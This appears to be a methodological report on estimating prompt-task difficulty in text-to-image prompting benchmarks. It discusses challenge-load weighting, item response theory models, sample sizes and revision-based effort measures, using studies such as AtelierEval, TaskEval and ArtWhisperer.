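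Two of the image models in *AtelierEval* show a similar change on simpler prompts. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reproduces their published GenEval results. GPT-Image-1 failed 15 percent of the counting prompts, 25 percent of the position prompts and 39 percent of the attribute binding prompts. SDXL failed 61, 85 and 77 percent respectively, so binding was hardest for GPT-Image-1 and position was hardest for SDXL. These rates can't be used directly as weights, because each binding prompt asks for two coloured objects, and a single colour must weigh less than the whole prompt's failure rate.

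Benchmark designers have to choose what counts as one challenge. Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque count a colour once for every object that must have it, so three red apples have a load of six. *AtelierEval* would probably count the same apples as one quantity and one attribute.

The *Imag-Eval* results also contain evidence of interaction. Even among the easy prompts, accuracy usually fell as a prompt combined more skills. In a regression that controls for prompt length, an increase of one standard deviation in load is associated with a drop in accuracy of 0.36 standard deviations for counting, 0.19 each for position and size, 0.13 for colour, and close to zero for emotion. Load includes the number of objects, and five apples are harder to get right than two, so some of the effect on counting must come from how load is defined. This explanation is less convincing for position.

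The same regression gives a reason to balance loads. Once load was taken into account, prompt length had no detectable effect on counting, position, size or colour, so a builder who is going to balance something would do better to balance challenges than prompt length.

### Equal load and opposite orders

Constrained and imitation tasks have nearly equal average loads (16.4 and 16.7), so comparing scores on them directly tests the balance. If load determined difficulty, each prompter should score about the same on both. The table gives the percentage of picture checklist items each prompter met using GPT-Image-1. The language models received the "skilled" instructions.

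| Prompter | Constrained | Imitation | Imitation minus constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48.1 | 76.5 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 77.5 | 31.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.7 | 74.3 | 27.6 |
| Skilled people | 81.5 | 70.4 | −11.1 |
| Novices | 62.8 | 43.8 | −19.0 |

The scores are far apart. Imitation tasks are much easier for the language models, while constrained tasks are easier for both groups of people.

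Chance is an unlikely explanation. *AtelierEval* doesn't report how much scores vary between tasks, but even with a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two averages over 120 tasks would have a standard error of only about 4 points.

The pattern appears with all four image models, so GPT-Image-1 isn't responsible for it either. Skilled people score higher on constrained tasks than on imitation tasks, by between 9.8 points with Gemini 3 Pro Image and 27.1 points with SDXL, while GPT-5.2 scores higher on imitation tasks. The reversal is already present in the prompts. Skilled people's prompts met 78.1 percent of the prompt checklist on constrained tasks and 71.3 percent on imitation tasks, while GPT-5.2's prompts met more of it on imitation tasks.

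Better weights can't fully balance the two categories. Any single set gives one category more weight, and that category should then be harder for everyone. Since GPT-5.2 and the skilled people had the same tasks, image model and judge, no single set can fit both. The weights have to depend on who writes the prompts, which also affects what an overall ranking of people and models can mean.

Open-ended tasks do have the lowest load and the highest scores, as expected if load tracks difficulty. But they also have no explicit constraints, so the lower load may not be why the scores are higher.

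### Why the scores might differ

*AtelierEval* attributes the language models' results to an advantage of "mimicry over planning". A picture gives the prompter something to copy, which is easier than working out a design from rules, and language models are better than people at putting what they see into words. The paper describes the two categories as having equally complex constraints, but it bases this on the counts, so its explanation depends on the assumption that equal counts mean equal complexity. The categories also differ in several other ways.

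One difference is the acceptance test. Every imitation target passed a stricter check, while some constrained tasks may contain requirements that no single picture can meet. This could lower constrained scores somewhat, but it can't account for GPT-5.2's 48.1 percent, because skilled people reached 81.5 percent on the same tasks with the same image model. It also can't explain why people found the imitation tasks harder, since the stricter check should have made those easier.

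The constrained and imitation tasks also differ in content. Typography is a tag on 76 of the constrained tasks but only 18 of the imitation tasks, and the imitation tasks contain no bans. *GenAI-Bench* (2024), which tested older image and video models on prompts developed with graphic designers, found negation to be the hardest skill. A shared primitive can also be stricter in one category than in the other. Quantity adds one to the load both in the comic strip, which requires exactly four panels, and in the cloud picture, which requires only "multiple" pillars.

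The form of the intent probably matters most for people. A constrained task lists its requirements, so a careful person can copy them into the prompt, but an imitation task shows a picture without indicating which details are on the checklist. Someone who describes the cloud, the arches and the pastel colours well still loses an item for leaving out the small discs in the water.

That should also help language models with constrained tasks, so their low scores on those tasks are strange. Pasting the task into the prompt would satisfy nearly every item on the prompt checklist, and the skilled instructions told the models to check that they had addressed every constraint. GPT-5.2 still met only 35.6 percent. The scores also hardly depend on the model. Across eight language models and both sets of instructions, constrained scores with GPT-Image-1 range from 44.6 to 48.7 percent, with the small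 GPT-4.1 Nano scoring highest, whereas imitation scores range from 50.8 to 77.5 percent.

If the constrained tasks were only harder, stronger models should still do better on them. Such a narrow range suggests that something common to all the language-model runs lowered the scores. The models may have summarised the requirements instead of repeating them, or they may have received the structured fields in a different form than people did. Reading a sample of the prompts would probably settle this quickly. Until then, the 28-point gap is weak evidence that imitation is easier for language models.

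### Giving the same intent in two forms

A fairer test would keep the content the same and change only its form. A builder could take an imitation task, such as the cloud picture, and rewrite its 15 checklist items as a list of requirements. Half the prompters would get the picture and half would get the list. Everyone would have the same image model, judge and checklist. The challenges would be identical in number, kind and strictness, and the experts would already have shown that one picture can satisfy them all. Any difference in scores would come from whether prompters were given the picture or the list.

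The same method works for other comparisons that a balanced load can't support. To test whether background detail makes a brief harder, for example, a builder could give one group the full hotel brief and another group a version without the hotel. The second version takes little extra work to write because it needs no new checklist, but each prompter should see only one version of a task.

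## Estimating difficulty from results

Benchmark builders can estimate a task's difficulty by having prompters attempt it and counting the failures, but the count depends on the prompters' ability. Item response theory corrects for ability, and it can also include separate effects for each image model and type of challenge. However, it needs far more attempts per task than *AtelierEval* collected from people, and its estimates apply only to prompters like those tested.

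### What a failure rate leaves out

Suppose ten of 20 novices fail a poster task, and ten of 20 skilled users fail a menu task. Both tasks have a 50 percent failure rate, but the menu task is almost certainly harder because better prompters failed it just as often. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, raise the same objection to rating questions by how many language models get them wrong. A good estimate also has to consider how capable those models are.

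Giving every task to a random sample of the same group solves the problem if the samples are large. *AtelierEval* assigned tasks at random, but only two of the 24 people in a group attempted each one. A task that happened to go to the two best novices will look easier than an equally hard task that went to the two worst.

### The Rasch model

The simplest model in item response theory is the Rasch model. It gives each prompter an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $b$, and only the difference between them matters:

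$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta - b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits. A prompter whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A one-logit advantage in ability over difficulty raises the chance of success to 73 percent, and a two-logit advantage raises it to 88 percent.

If the novices in the example have an ability of −1 and half of them pass the poster task, that task's difficulty is −1. If the skilled users have an ability of 1 and half of them pass the menu task, that task's difficulty is 1. The model can then predict unobserved results, such as how novices would do on the menu task.

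| Prompter's ability | Passes the poster (difficulty −1) | Passes the menu (difficulty 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 12% |
| 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% |

The menu's failure rate ranges from 88 to 50 percent depending on the group, but its difficulty stays at 1.

In practice nobody knows the abilities in advance, so software estimates them from the same results. It finds the abilities and difficulties that make the observed passes and failures most likely. A prompter who passes a task that strong prompters fail gets a higher ability estimate, and a task that weak prompters pass gets a lower difficulty estimate. This only works if the groups' attempts overlap. If the novices had attempted only posters and the skilled users only menus, the results could not show whether the menus were harder or the skilled users were less skilled than assumed. *AtelierEval* avoids this problem because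 both groups attempted every task.

The Rasch model also assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for everyone. A common extension, the two-parameter model, relaxes this by adding a discrimination $a$, which describes how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

If one task has $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$ and another has $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, a prompter with an ability of −1 passes the first 38 percent of the time and the second 5 percent. A prompter with an ability of 2 passes them 73 and 95 percent of the time, so the task with the higher difficulty is easier for that prompter. The extension still allows only reversals that depend on general ability, so it can't represent two equally able prompters who are good at different things.

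### Adding the image model

In an exam, the result depends on the student and the question. In a prompting benchmark it also depends on the image model, and a many-facet Rasch model gives that its own term:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_p - b_t - m_i)$$

Here $\theta_p$ is the ability of prompter $p$, $b_t$ is the difficulty of task $t$, and $m_i$ is the handicap that image model $i$ adds. A builder can add a term for a judge's strictness in the same way. If a prompter with an ability of 2 attempts the menu, the chance of success is 82 percent with an image model whose handicap is −0.5 and 50 percent with one whose handicap is 1.

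If the model holds, a builder who replaces one image model with another has to estimate only one new number and can keep all the task difficulties. But this requires each image model to make every task harder or easier by the same number of logits. As a rough check, the table converts the average scores for GPT-5.2's prompts under the skilled instructions to logits and subtracts SDXL's score from Gemini 3 Pro Image's.

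| Category | Gemini 3 Pro Image | SDXL | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 94.4% | 85.7% | 1.0 |
| Constrained | 46.8% | 34.1% | 0.5 |
| Imitation | 79.2% | 37.9% | 1.8 |

Fitting the model to individual results would give somewhat different numbers, but a single handicap for SDXL clearly isn't enough. The builder would need a separate one for each category, and perhaps for each type of challenge within a category.

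Results from running the same prompt on several image models also aren't independent. *AtelierEval* ran every prompt on four image models, so a prompter who forgets to exclude people from the hotel print probably fails four times for one mistake. A statistical model that treats these as four independent failures will make the difficulty estimate look much more certain than it is. The builder can average over the image models first, or add a term to the statistical model for each individual prompt.

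### A weight for each type of challenge

The models so far give each task a difficulty but don't explain it. Fischer developed the linear logistic test model from the idea that a question's difficulty comes from the mental operations it requires. The model keeps the Rasch formula but builds each difficulty from parts:

$$b_t = c + \sum_j q_{tj}\,\eta_j$$

In prompting, $q_{tj}$ would be the number of times challenge primitive $j$ occurs in task $t$, and $\eta_j$ would be the number of logits that each occurrence adds. The constant $c$ only sets the zero point of the scale. The builder fills in the counts, and the software estimates the weights $\eta_j$ from the results.

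Suppose each colour adds 0.1 logits to the difficulty, each position 0.5 and each caption 0.9, and $c$ is −1.8. A poster with three colours and one position has a difficulty of −1, and a menu with one colour and three captions has a difficulty of 1. A ticket with two captions and one position would have a difficulty of 0.5, so a prompter with an ability of 0 should pass it 38 percent of the time. The builder can predict this before anyone attempts the ticket, which isn't possible with an ordinary Rasch model. According to Winsteps' *LLTM*, a manual page for Rasch software, the most successful use of the approach is the Lexile system, which predicts how hard English prose is to read.

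Baghaei and Kubinger (2015), in *Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R*, review how the model has performed in education. Fischer first applied it in 1973 to a calculus test with 29 questions, using eight operations such as differentiating a polynomial or applying the quotient rule. Six of the eight added significantly to difficulty. The difficulties rebuilt from the weights correlated at 0.87 with those from the ordinary Rasch model, so the operations accounted for about three quarters of the variation. This is impressive, but it slightly overstates how well the operations explain difficulty, because eight adjustable weights can fit 29 questions fairly well by chance. Eight meaningless labels would typically reach a correlation of about 0.5.

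In other tests, the operations alone did not explain the difficulties. For a university statistics exam, the model fitted once the researcher added the length of each question and its place in the booklet. For a German reading test, the model also had to include the number of answer options. A model for a prompting benchmark would probably need similar additions, such as the length of the brief, whether the intent is a text or a picture, and when in the session the prompter saw the task.

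Before using the model, the builder has to check that the ordinary Rasch model fits, because explaining the difficulties is only useful if they hold for all test-takers. A likelihood ratio test then checks whether giving every task its own difficulty predicts the results significantly better than building the difficulties from the weights. With many test-takers, the test rejects even good explanations. In a study of fraction problems with 2,612 students, it rejected a model based on six operations even though the model reproduced the difficulties with a correlation of 0.95.

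Winsteps recommends a simpler procedure, estimating the difficulties with a many-facet model first and then using ordinary regression to relate them to the components. This seems safer for prompting because regression allows two tasks with identical component counts to differ in difficulty. The linear logistic model assumes they are equally hard, which seems implausible for prompting briefs. However, regression is less sensitive because it treats each task as one observation. On the fraction problems, it showed clear effects for only four of the six operations.

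Either method needs tasks with different combinations of challenges, so the near-universal bans in *AtelierEval*'s constrained tasks would be a problem here too.

### The spread of difficulty in 25 benchmarks

A builder can use difficulty estimates to check whether the benchmark has too many tasks of one kind. Sun and colleagues analyzed 25 popular benchmarks this way, in mathematics, coding, science, logic, medicine, instruction following and agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps with tools.

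For the 21 non-agentic benchmarks, the researchers chose 12 language models from across a public leaderboard, with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. Each model answered each question between 4 and 32 times, with the most runs on short mathematics competitions. The agentic results came from an existing leaderboard with one run per task. The researchers then fitted a Rasch model, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, and rescaled each benchmark's difficulties from 0 for the easiest question to 1 for the hardest.

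Their first diagnostic is the distance between the benchmark's difficulties and the spread its builder wants. By default that is an even spread, because a builder who doesn't know where models will differ has no reason to favour one level of difficulty. With $n$ questions in order of difficulty, the distance is

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left| z_{(i)} - \frac{i - 0.5}{n} \right|$$

where $z_{(i)}$ is the difficulty of the $i$-th easiest question. It is the average distance that the questions would have to move along the scale to be evenly spaced. In 10 of the 25 benchmarks it is at least 0.10. ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, is furthest from even at 0.178, and IFEval is at 0.159.

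A theorem in the study limits how much an uneven spread can distort a comparison of two models:

$$|D_B - D_\mu| \le L\,W$$

$D_B$ is the gap between the models' scores on the benchmark, $D_\mu$ is the gap they would have with the desired spread, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty. Suppose two models do equally well on the easiest questions, and the gap between them grows steadily to 50 points on the hardest. $L$ is then 0.5, and an evenly spread benchmark would show a gap of 25 points. With ScienceQA's distance of 0.178, the distortion is at most 8.9 points, so the benchmark would show a gap between about 16 and 34 points. The benchmark can reverse the models' order only if the gap with the desired spread is 8.9 points or less.

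The theorem assumes that a model's chance of success depends only on a question's difficulty. In a prompting benchmark, a caption task and a mood task could have the same average difficulty and still favour different prompters. The limit therefore covers distortion from having too many easy or hard tasks, but not from having too many caption tasks.

The second diagnostic is the largest gap between neighbouring difficulties. If a model improves only at difficulties inside the gap, where the benchmark has no questions, its score may not change, however often the builder repeats the test. Eight benchmarks have a gap of at least a tenth of the scale. Most of these benchmarks are small, but HumanEval, with 164 programming questions, has a gap of 0.165. Both diagnostics are somewhat sensitive to outliers, because one extremely hard question stretches the scale and squeezes the others together.

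Removing questions to make the spread of difficulty more even seems to make benchmarks agree more on how models rank. Sun and colleagues did this for eight mathematics benchmarks and compared each one's ranking of the models with the ranking from the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing the same number of questions at random gave 0.895. Most of the gain came from Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. The other benchmarks mostly agreed well already.

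The study also describes a way to add tasks later with little extra work. The builder gives the new task to models whose abilities are already known, keeps those abilities fixed and estimates only the task's difficulty. The best estimate is the difficulty at which the expected number of successes equals the observed number. If three models with abilities of −1, 0 and 1 attempt a new task ten times each and succeed 13 times in total, its difficulty is about 0.31.

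### Separating the task from the prompt

The benchmarks in that study give every model the same wording of each question, so a question can seem hard only because it is awkwardly worded. To address this, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2024), in *TaskEval*, took 164 Python tasks from HumanEval+ and 200 from ClassEval, and had GPT-4 write 18 prompts for each task, with six phrasings at each of three levels of detail. Two of the researchers checked that the prompts still described the same task. Five code-writing models, all long out of date, then wrote five programs from each prompt, so each model wrote 90 programs per task.

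A model's score on a task is the share of its 90 programs that pass all the tests. Because this score is a fraction rather than a pass or fail, the researchers used a version of item response theory for scores between 0 and 1. Ability and difficulty also run from 0 to 1, and a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty should score one half.

Some tasks seemed much easier or harder with their original prompt than with the new ones. All five models solved a database task with its original prompt, but its estimated difficulty was 0.75. The original prompt included an example that practically gave away the answer, and the new prompts left examples out. Every model failed a task that checks whether a list is in order when given the original prompt, which allowed no "more than 1 duplicate" of a number, but the task's estimated difficulty was only 0.17. Programs were more often correct when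 the prompt said that no number may appear more than twice.

Tambon and colleagues average over prompts to measure a task's difficulty without the effect of its wording. The builder of a prompting benchmark wants to measure that effect. The database task would make a good test of prompting, because a prompter who thinks to include an example gets a correct program and most others don't. A task with the same average score but little variation between prompts would be useless for this, even if its difficulty suited the benchmark. It therefore makes sense to publish each task's average success rate and how much that rate varies from prompt to prompt.

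Estimating either number takes many different prompts, and making more pictures from each prompt is a poor substitute. A formula from Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, shows why. They derived it for the average score of a whole benchmark, but it applies equally to one task with $n$ prompts and $k$ pictures per prompt:

$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{\mu - \mu^2 - s^2}{nk} + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

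Here $\mu$ is the average success rate and $s$ is the standard deviation of the rate between prompts. Extra pictures per prompt shrink only the first term. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $s = 0.3$, two prompts with four pictures each give a standard error of 25 percentage points. Eight prompts with one picture each use the same number of pictures but give a standard error of 18 points. Even an unlimited number of pictures from two prompts would give a standard error of 21 points.

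### Finding faulty tasks

Estimates from results can also reveal tasks that are broken rather than hard. In TaskEval, some tasks had negative discrimination, meaning weaker models did better on them than stronger ones. Tambon and colleagues inspected the 12 of these tasks that most models failed and found faulty wording in eight. One asked for a cosine function that relies on another function, but didn't mention that the other function already converts degrees to radians. The stronger models sensibly converted the angle themselves, and the second conversion made the answer wrong.

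Zhang, Cai and Chen used a single model, Llama 3.1 70B, to find flawed questions in a set of school mathematics problems. They had it answer each question 50 times and picked out 18 that it nearly always got wrong while giving much the same answer each time. Eight of the 18 had a wrong answer key or more than one reasonable reading.

About half of the suspicious tasks in these two studies were therefore faulty, so such tasks are worth inspecting but shouldn't be deleted automatically. In a prompting benchmark, a task that skilled users fail more often than novices is also worth inspecting, because its checklist may contain an item that only a very literal reader would put in the prompt.

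### How many attempts a task needs

The precision of a Rasch difficulty depends on the number of attempts and on how evenly they divide into passes and failures. If the prompters' abilities are known, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum P(1 - P)}}$$

where $P$ is the chance of success in each attempt. The error is smallest when every $P$ is one half. Each attempt then contributes 0.25 to the sum, and $n$ attempts give $2/\sqrt{n}$ logits. Linacre (1994), in *Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability*, gives $3/\sqrt{n}$ as a reasonable upper limit, for tasks that about 87 percent of people pass or fail.

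The table shows the best case for *AtelierEval*'s two human attempts per task in each group, and for larger numbers of attempts. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval for the true chance of success of a prompter who seems to have an even chance on the task.

| Attempts per task | Standard error in logits | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 6–94% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 12–88% |
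| 24 | 0.41 | 31–69% |
| 45 | 0.30 | 36–64% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 40–60% |

Two pass-or-fail attempts provide almost no information about a task's difficulty. If the chance of passing is even, both attempts will have the same result half the time, and the best-fitting difficulty will then be infinitely high or low. Sun and colleagues prevent infinite estimates by assuming beforehand that difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one logit. With only two attempts, that assumption would have at least twice as much weight in the estimate as the results.

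Estimating a task's difficulty with a standard error of 0.3 logits takes about 45 attempts. *Computer Adaptive Tests (CAT), Item Selection, Standard Errors and Stopping Rules* gives a figure of 53 for tasks that 70 percent of people pass, and the standard error formula gives 124 for tasks that 90 percent pass. For most purposes, Linacre recommends a smaller sample of 30 people, which is enough to get within one logit of the stable value with 95 percent confidence. As a rule of thumb, he recommends at least eight successes and eight failures.

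To get 45 attempts at each of 360 tasks, *AtelierEval* would have needed 16,200 attempts per group, or 540 people doing 30 tasks each. It could instead have given the same 30 tasks to all 24 people it had, for a standard error of 0.41 at best, but it would then have covered far fewer kinds of task.

Its design is much better for comparing people than for comparing tasks. The Rasch formula treats people and tasks alike, so 30 tasks can measure a person's ability with a standard error of about 0.37 logits. Errors in the estimated difficulties of single tasks matter little here because they largely cancel out. Linacre cites Wright and Douglas, who found that such random errors no longer noticeably bias people's measures once a test has more than 30 questions.

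The results may also be enough to estimate a weight for each type of challenge, because every task that contains a type provides data on its weight. The 720 attempts per group are far too few to estimate 360 separate difficulties, but they may suffice for nine weights if the tasks vary enough in which types they contain.

Builders can reduce the number of attempts by matching tasks to prompters. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty and discrimination of existing questions from the results of 102 language models. Each new model then received the questions that would reveal most about it, mainly those with a difficulty close to its estimated ability. With ten questions per benchmark, the average error in predicting a model's rank on a related benchmark was 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an earlier way of choosing ten questions.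 But this saves effort only when testing later prompters, because someone must first collect the results used to estimate the difficulties.

### What checklist scores add

The calculation above treats each attempt as one pass or fail, but *AtelierEval* records a checklist for each one, which carries more information. Under Linacre's rule, a score is worth roughly as many pass-or-fail results as it has levels, minus one. The comic strip's 21 items allow 22 scores, so two attempts could be worth up to 42 results, for a standard error of 0.31. The hotel print has six items, so two attempts could be worth up to 12 results, for a standard error of 0.58.

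The items are correlated, although these figures treat them as independent. A missing panel makes several items fail at once, and a careless prompter tends to miss more items of every kind. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of items $m$ by $1 + (m - 1)r$, where $r$ is the average correlation between items. If $r$ is 0.3, the strip's 21 items carry only as much information as three independent ones, and two attempts give a standard error of 0.82 for the strip and 0.91 for the print. Both are better than 1.41 but still far above 0.3. A longer checklist hardly helps, so the builder needs more prompters.

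*The effect of sample size on item parameter estimation*, an analysis of data from a high-stakes exam, likewise finds that the real errors for questions with several score levels can be substantially larger than the model's standard errors. Models that give each task its own scoring scale also need a lot of data. Linacre recommends at least ten observations at each score level, which would mean 220 attempts at the comic strip alone.

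A language model can easily attempt a task many times, but every attempt comes from the same prompter. Running GPT-5.2 on a task 45 times would establish how hard the task is for GPT-5.2, but it would be very weak evidence of how hard the task is for language models in general, just as one novice's 45 attempts would be weak evidence about novices in general.

### The population objection

Item response theory is meant to estimate difficulties that don't depend on who took the test. This works only if the statistical model fits the data, and only for people or language models similar to those tested. A difficulty estimated from 12 language models arguably still depends on which 12 were tested.

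Sun and colleagues tested this in part. They left out each of the 12 models in turn and re-estimated the difficulties. The correlation with the original estimates never fell below 0.91, so no single model determines the results. But each new estimate still used 11 of the original 12 models, so the check can't show what would happen with new models, let alone with people.

They also compared pairs of questions and counted how often a model did worse on the one that was easier overall, with less reassuring results. This happened in 6 percent of cases on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, but in 29 percent on a set of ordering puzzles with five objects. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, since each model answered each question only four times. Still, a common order of difficulty describes some benchmarks much better than others.

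More elaborate statistical models don't obviously solve the problem. For 21 of the 25 benchmarks, the Rasch model did better than the two-parameter model on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, and models with several kinds of ability gave no stable estimates. These results came from only 12 language models, so they mostly show that there was too little data to support anything more complicated. Hofmann and colleagues had 102 language models and used discriminations, but they also got worse results when they tried several kinds of ability.

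In *AtelierEval*, tasks do not have the same order of difficulty for everyone. Estimated from average scores with GPT-Image-1, constrained tasks were about 1.3 logits harder than imitation tasks for GPT-5.2, but about 0.6 logits easier for skilled people. Pooling the two groups in equal numbers would make constrained tasks appear about 0.3 logits harder, which is wrong for both. Such a difference between groups of equal overall ability is called differential item functioning, and it must be tested for separately.

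Zhang, Cai and Chen take the most radical position, arguing that pooled difficulties can mislead anyone who cares about one particular model. They prefer to use that model's own success rate over many attempts. This is the right choice for a developer improving a single prompter, but a benchmark that ranks many prompters needs a common scale, which separate success rates don't provide.

Builders can at least check whether a common scale is reasonable, for example by splitting the test-takers into high and low scorers, estimating the difficulties in each half and seeing whether they agree. Baghaei and Kubinger ran this check on a 12-question reading test taken by 1,550 applicants to doctoral programmes, and found no significant disagreement. Linacre recommends similar comparisons between men and women or young and old whenever the sample is large enough. For prompting, the obvious comparisons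 are between novices and skilled users, and between older and newer language models.

The last comparison will need to be repeated as models change. A builder could keep about 30 tasks private and give them many times to each new generation of prompters. If the differences in difficulty between tasks stay the same, the old difficulty estimates are still usable and only the prompters' abilities have risen. If captions have become easy while exact counts have stayed hard, the builder has to estimate the difficulties again.

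## Measuring difficulty by attempts and effort

A failure rate counts a prompter who would have succeeded on the second try the same as one who would never have succeeded. Benchmark builders can separate the two by measuring how many prompts or how much time success takes. These measures are useful when people can revise their prompts, but they also reflect luck and persistence, and they can rank tasks differently from a benchmark that allows only one prompt.

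### A picture-matching game

Vodrahalli and Zou (2023), in *ArtWhisperer*, ran an online game in which players saw a target picture and wrote prompts to recreate it. After each prompt, they saw the resulting picture and a similarity score from 0 to 100, and could revise the prompt. The image model was Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is now long out of date. Over about two months, around 2,250 players submitted 51,026 prompts for 191 targets, averaging roughly nine prompts each time someone played a target.

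The game fixed the seed, the number that sets an image model's random starting point. The same prompt therefore always gave the same picture, so players couldn't improve their result by resubmitting it.

The average score rose from 56.7 on the first prompt to 73.0 at the end, but only 48.6 percent of revisions raised the score. Another 10.2 percent left it about the same, and the rest lowered it.

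Vodrahalli and Zou modelled these changes in score as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next score depends only on the current one. They divided the scores into five bands, from 0–20 to 81–100, and counted how often players moved from one band to another. They measured a target's difficulty by its expected stopping time, the average number of prompts needed to reach the top band.

### Calculating the expected number of prompts

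If $P_{ij}$ is the chance that the next prompt moves a player from band $i$ to band $j$, the expected number of further prompts from band $i$ is

$$h_i = 1 + \sum_{j \ne \text{top}} P_{ij}\, h_j$$

The 1 is the next prompt, and the sum is what the player can expect to need after it. For a new player, the total is

$$T = 1 + \sum_{j \ne \text{top}} s_j\, h_j$$

where $s_j$ is the share of first prompts that land in band $j$. Vodrahalli and Zou estimated $T$ by simulating many series of prompts, but a small chain is easy to solve by hand. This invented one has only three bands.

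| Current band | Next prompt lands low | Next prompt lands in the middle | Next prompt reaches the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (first prompt) | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Low | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Middle | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The equations are

$$h_{low} = 1 + 0.6\,h_{low} + 0.4\,h_{mid}, \qquad h_{mid} = 1 + 0.2\,h_{low} + 0.4\,h_{mid}$$

and their solution is $h_{low} = 6.25$ and $h_{mid} = 3.75$. A new player therefore needs $1 + 0.65 \times 6.25 + 0.25 \times 3.75 = 6$ prompts on average.

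The chain has the advantage of also using the results of players who gave up. But it assumes that they would have done as well as the players who continued from the same band, which can make a target look too easy. Suppose half the players have a 50 percent chance of success with each prompt and the other half have a 5 percent chance. The two groups need an average of 2 and 20 prompts, or 11 overall. If players quit after five failed prompts, the pooled success rate is about 18 percent per prompt, and the estimate is only 5.4 prompts. This is a realistic worry because half of the series in ArtWhisperer had five prompts or fewer.

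The expected stopping time is also misleading for targets that nobody matches, because it then depends on how many prompts players submitted. Vodrahalli and Zou add one imaginary move between every pair of bands so that no estimated chance is zero. If players submitted 45 prompts from each starting point and never reached the top band, the estimated chance of reaching it is 1 in 50, and the expected stopping time is 50 prompts. With 95 prompts from each, it would be 100. A builder should therefore list unsolved tasks separately instead of giving them a stopping time.

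### Easy and hard targets

The easy targets included a fly on a leaf and a drawing of Barack Obama, which both have a clear subject that probably appears often in the image model's training data. Targets with complex, ambiguous content took longer. Players needed the fewest prompts for famous people, landmarks, cities, nature and real photographs, and the most for fantasy scenes, art and AI-generated pictures. The prompts behind the AI-generated targets often named internet artists or styles that most players wouldn't have known.

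Ranking the groups by average score would have given a different order. Nature pictures had the lowest average score, 53.8, yet were among the quickest to reach the top band. The average score weights every prompt equally, while the stopping time weights every target equally, so a few popular but difficult nature pictures could explain the difference.

Targets also took longer when their original prompts produced more varied pictures, which Vodrahalli and Zou measured by running each prompt with many different seeds. This is probably because a prompt that produces varied pictures leaves out many details, which players then had to put into words. The variation can't have disrupted their attempts directly, because the game fixed the seed.

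This finding could help a builder predict a task's difficulty before anyone attempts it. The prediction requires only a reference prompt for each target picture and a few dozen runs of the image model. The builder would still have to check that the relationship holds for current image models.

Stopping times, like failure rates, depend on the prompter. Players who named the famous person or landmark in a target picture needed significantly fewer prompts than those who never did. GPT-4, given up to 20 attempts per target, needed no more prompts than human players did for any group of pictures.

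### How much people improve by revising

A target can take many prompts because the prompter is struggling or because the image model can't draw it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two by splitting the shortfall in a result:

$$r^*_{all} - r = (r^*_{all} - r^*_{model}) + (r^*_{model} - r)$$

Here $r$ measures how well the finished picture serves the user's goal, $r^*_{model}$ is the highest $r$ the image model could have achieved, and $r^*_{all}$ is the highest $r$ possible for any picture. The first bracket is the loss from the image model's limitations, and the second is the loss from the user not getting the best picture the model could make.

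Each image model generated its own targets from random captions, so every target was an image the model could produce. Then 277 people tried to reproduce 554 of these targets, with five prompts each, across ten image models. Other people judged the results. The seed was not fixed, so even the original caption would usually have produced a somewhat different picture.

The judges rated 60 percent of the attempts unsatisfactory. They would have been very unsatisfied with 27 percent and very satisfied with 10 percent. The fifth picture was closer to the target than the first in 62 percent of the series, where 50 percent would mean no improvement. That share ranged from 51 percent for SD3-large to 74 percent for Photon-flash.

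A smaller study with five language models found no detectable improvement across attempts. Participants had to get a model to turn a news headline into a given stylised version, without using that version's new words in their prompts. Their last attempt was better than their first 47 percent of the time.

The prompts were often better than the pictures suggest. In 54 percent of cases, judges thought a participant's first prompt described the target better than it described the picture it produced. Many participants evidently wrote a reasonable description, but the image model drew something else that loosely fitted it.

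### Effort as a sign of skill

People's improvement looks larger when measured from the first attempt to the best one rather than to the last. The best of the five pictures was on average 23 percent more similar to the target than the first, according to an automatic measure, but some of this gain comes from having five chances.

To estimate how much, Vafa and colleagues took 100 of the series and had GPT-4o write variations of each person's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the pictures. This blind rewriting achieved 52 percent of the human improvement with as many attempts as the person had, and 87 percent with 20 rewrites.

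These figures are close to what repeated random draws would give. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the best of five pictures is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than the first, and the best of 21 is 1.89 standard deviations better. Going from four rewrites to 20 should therefore multiply the improvement by about 1.6, and the actual factor was 1.7. Some of the improvement may not be due to luck, because the researchers asked GPT-4o for "more detailed" variations, and extra detail can improve a short prompt even when the writer can't see the target.

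The number of prompts someone needs is therefore weak evidence of skill. The player in the invented chain needs six prompts on average, but so does someone who learns nothing and has a one in six chance of success with each prompt. The standard deviation for that second person is about 5.5 prompts, so one series can take two prompts and the next twelve. A series can also be long because a skilled prompter won't accept a mediocre picture.

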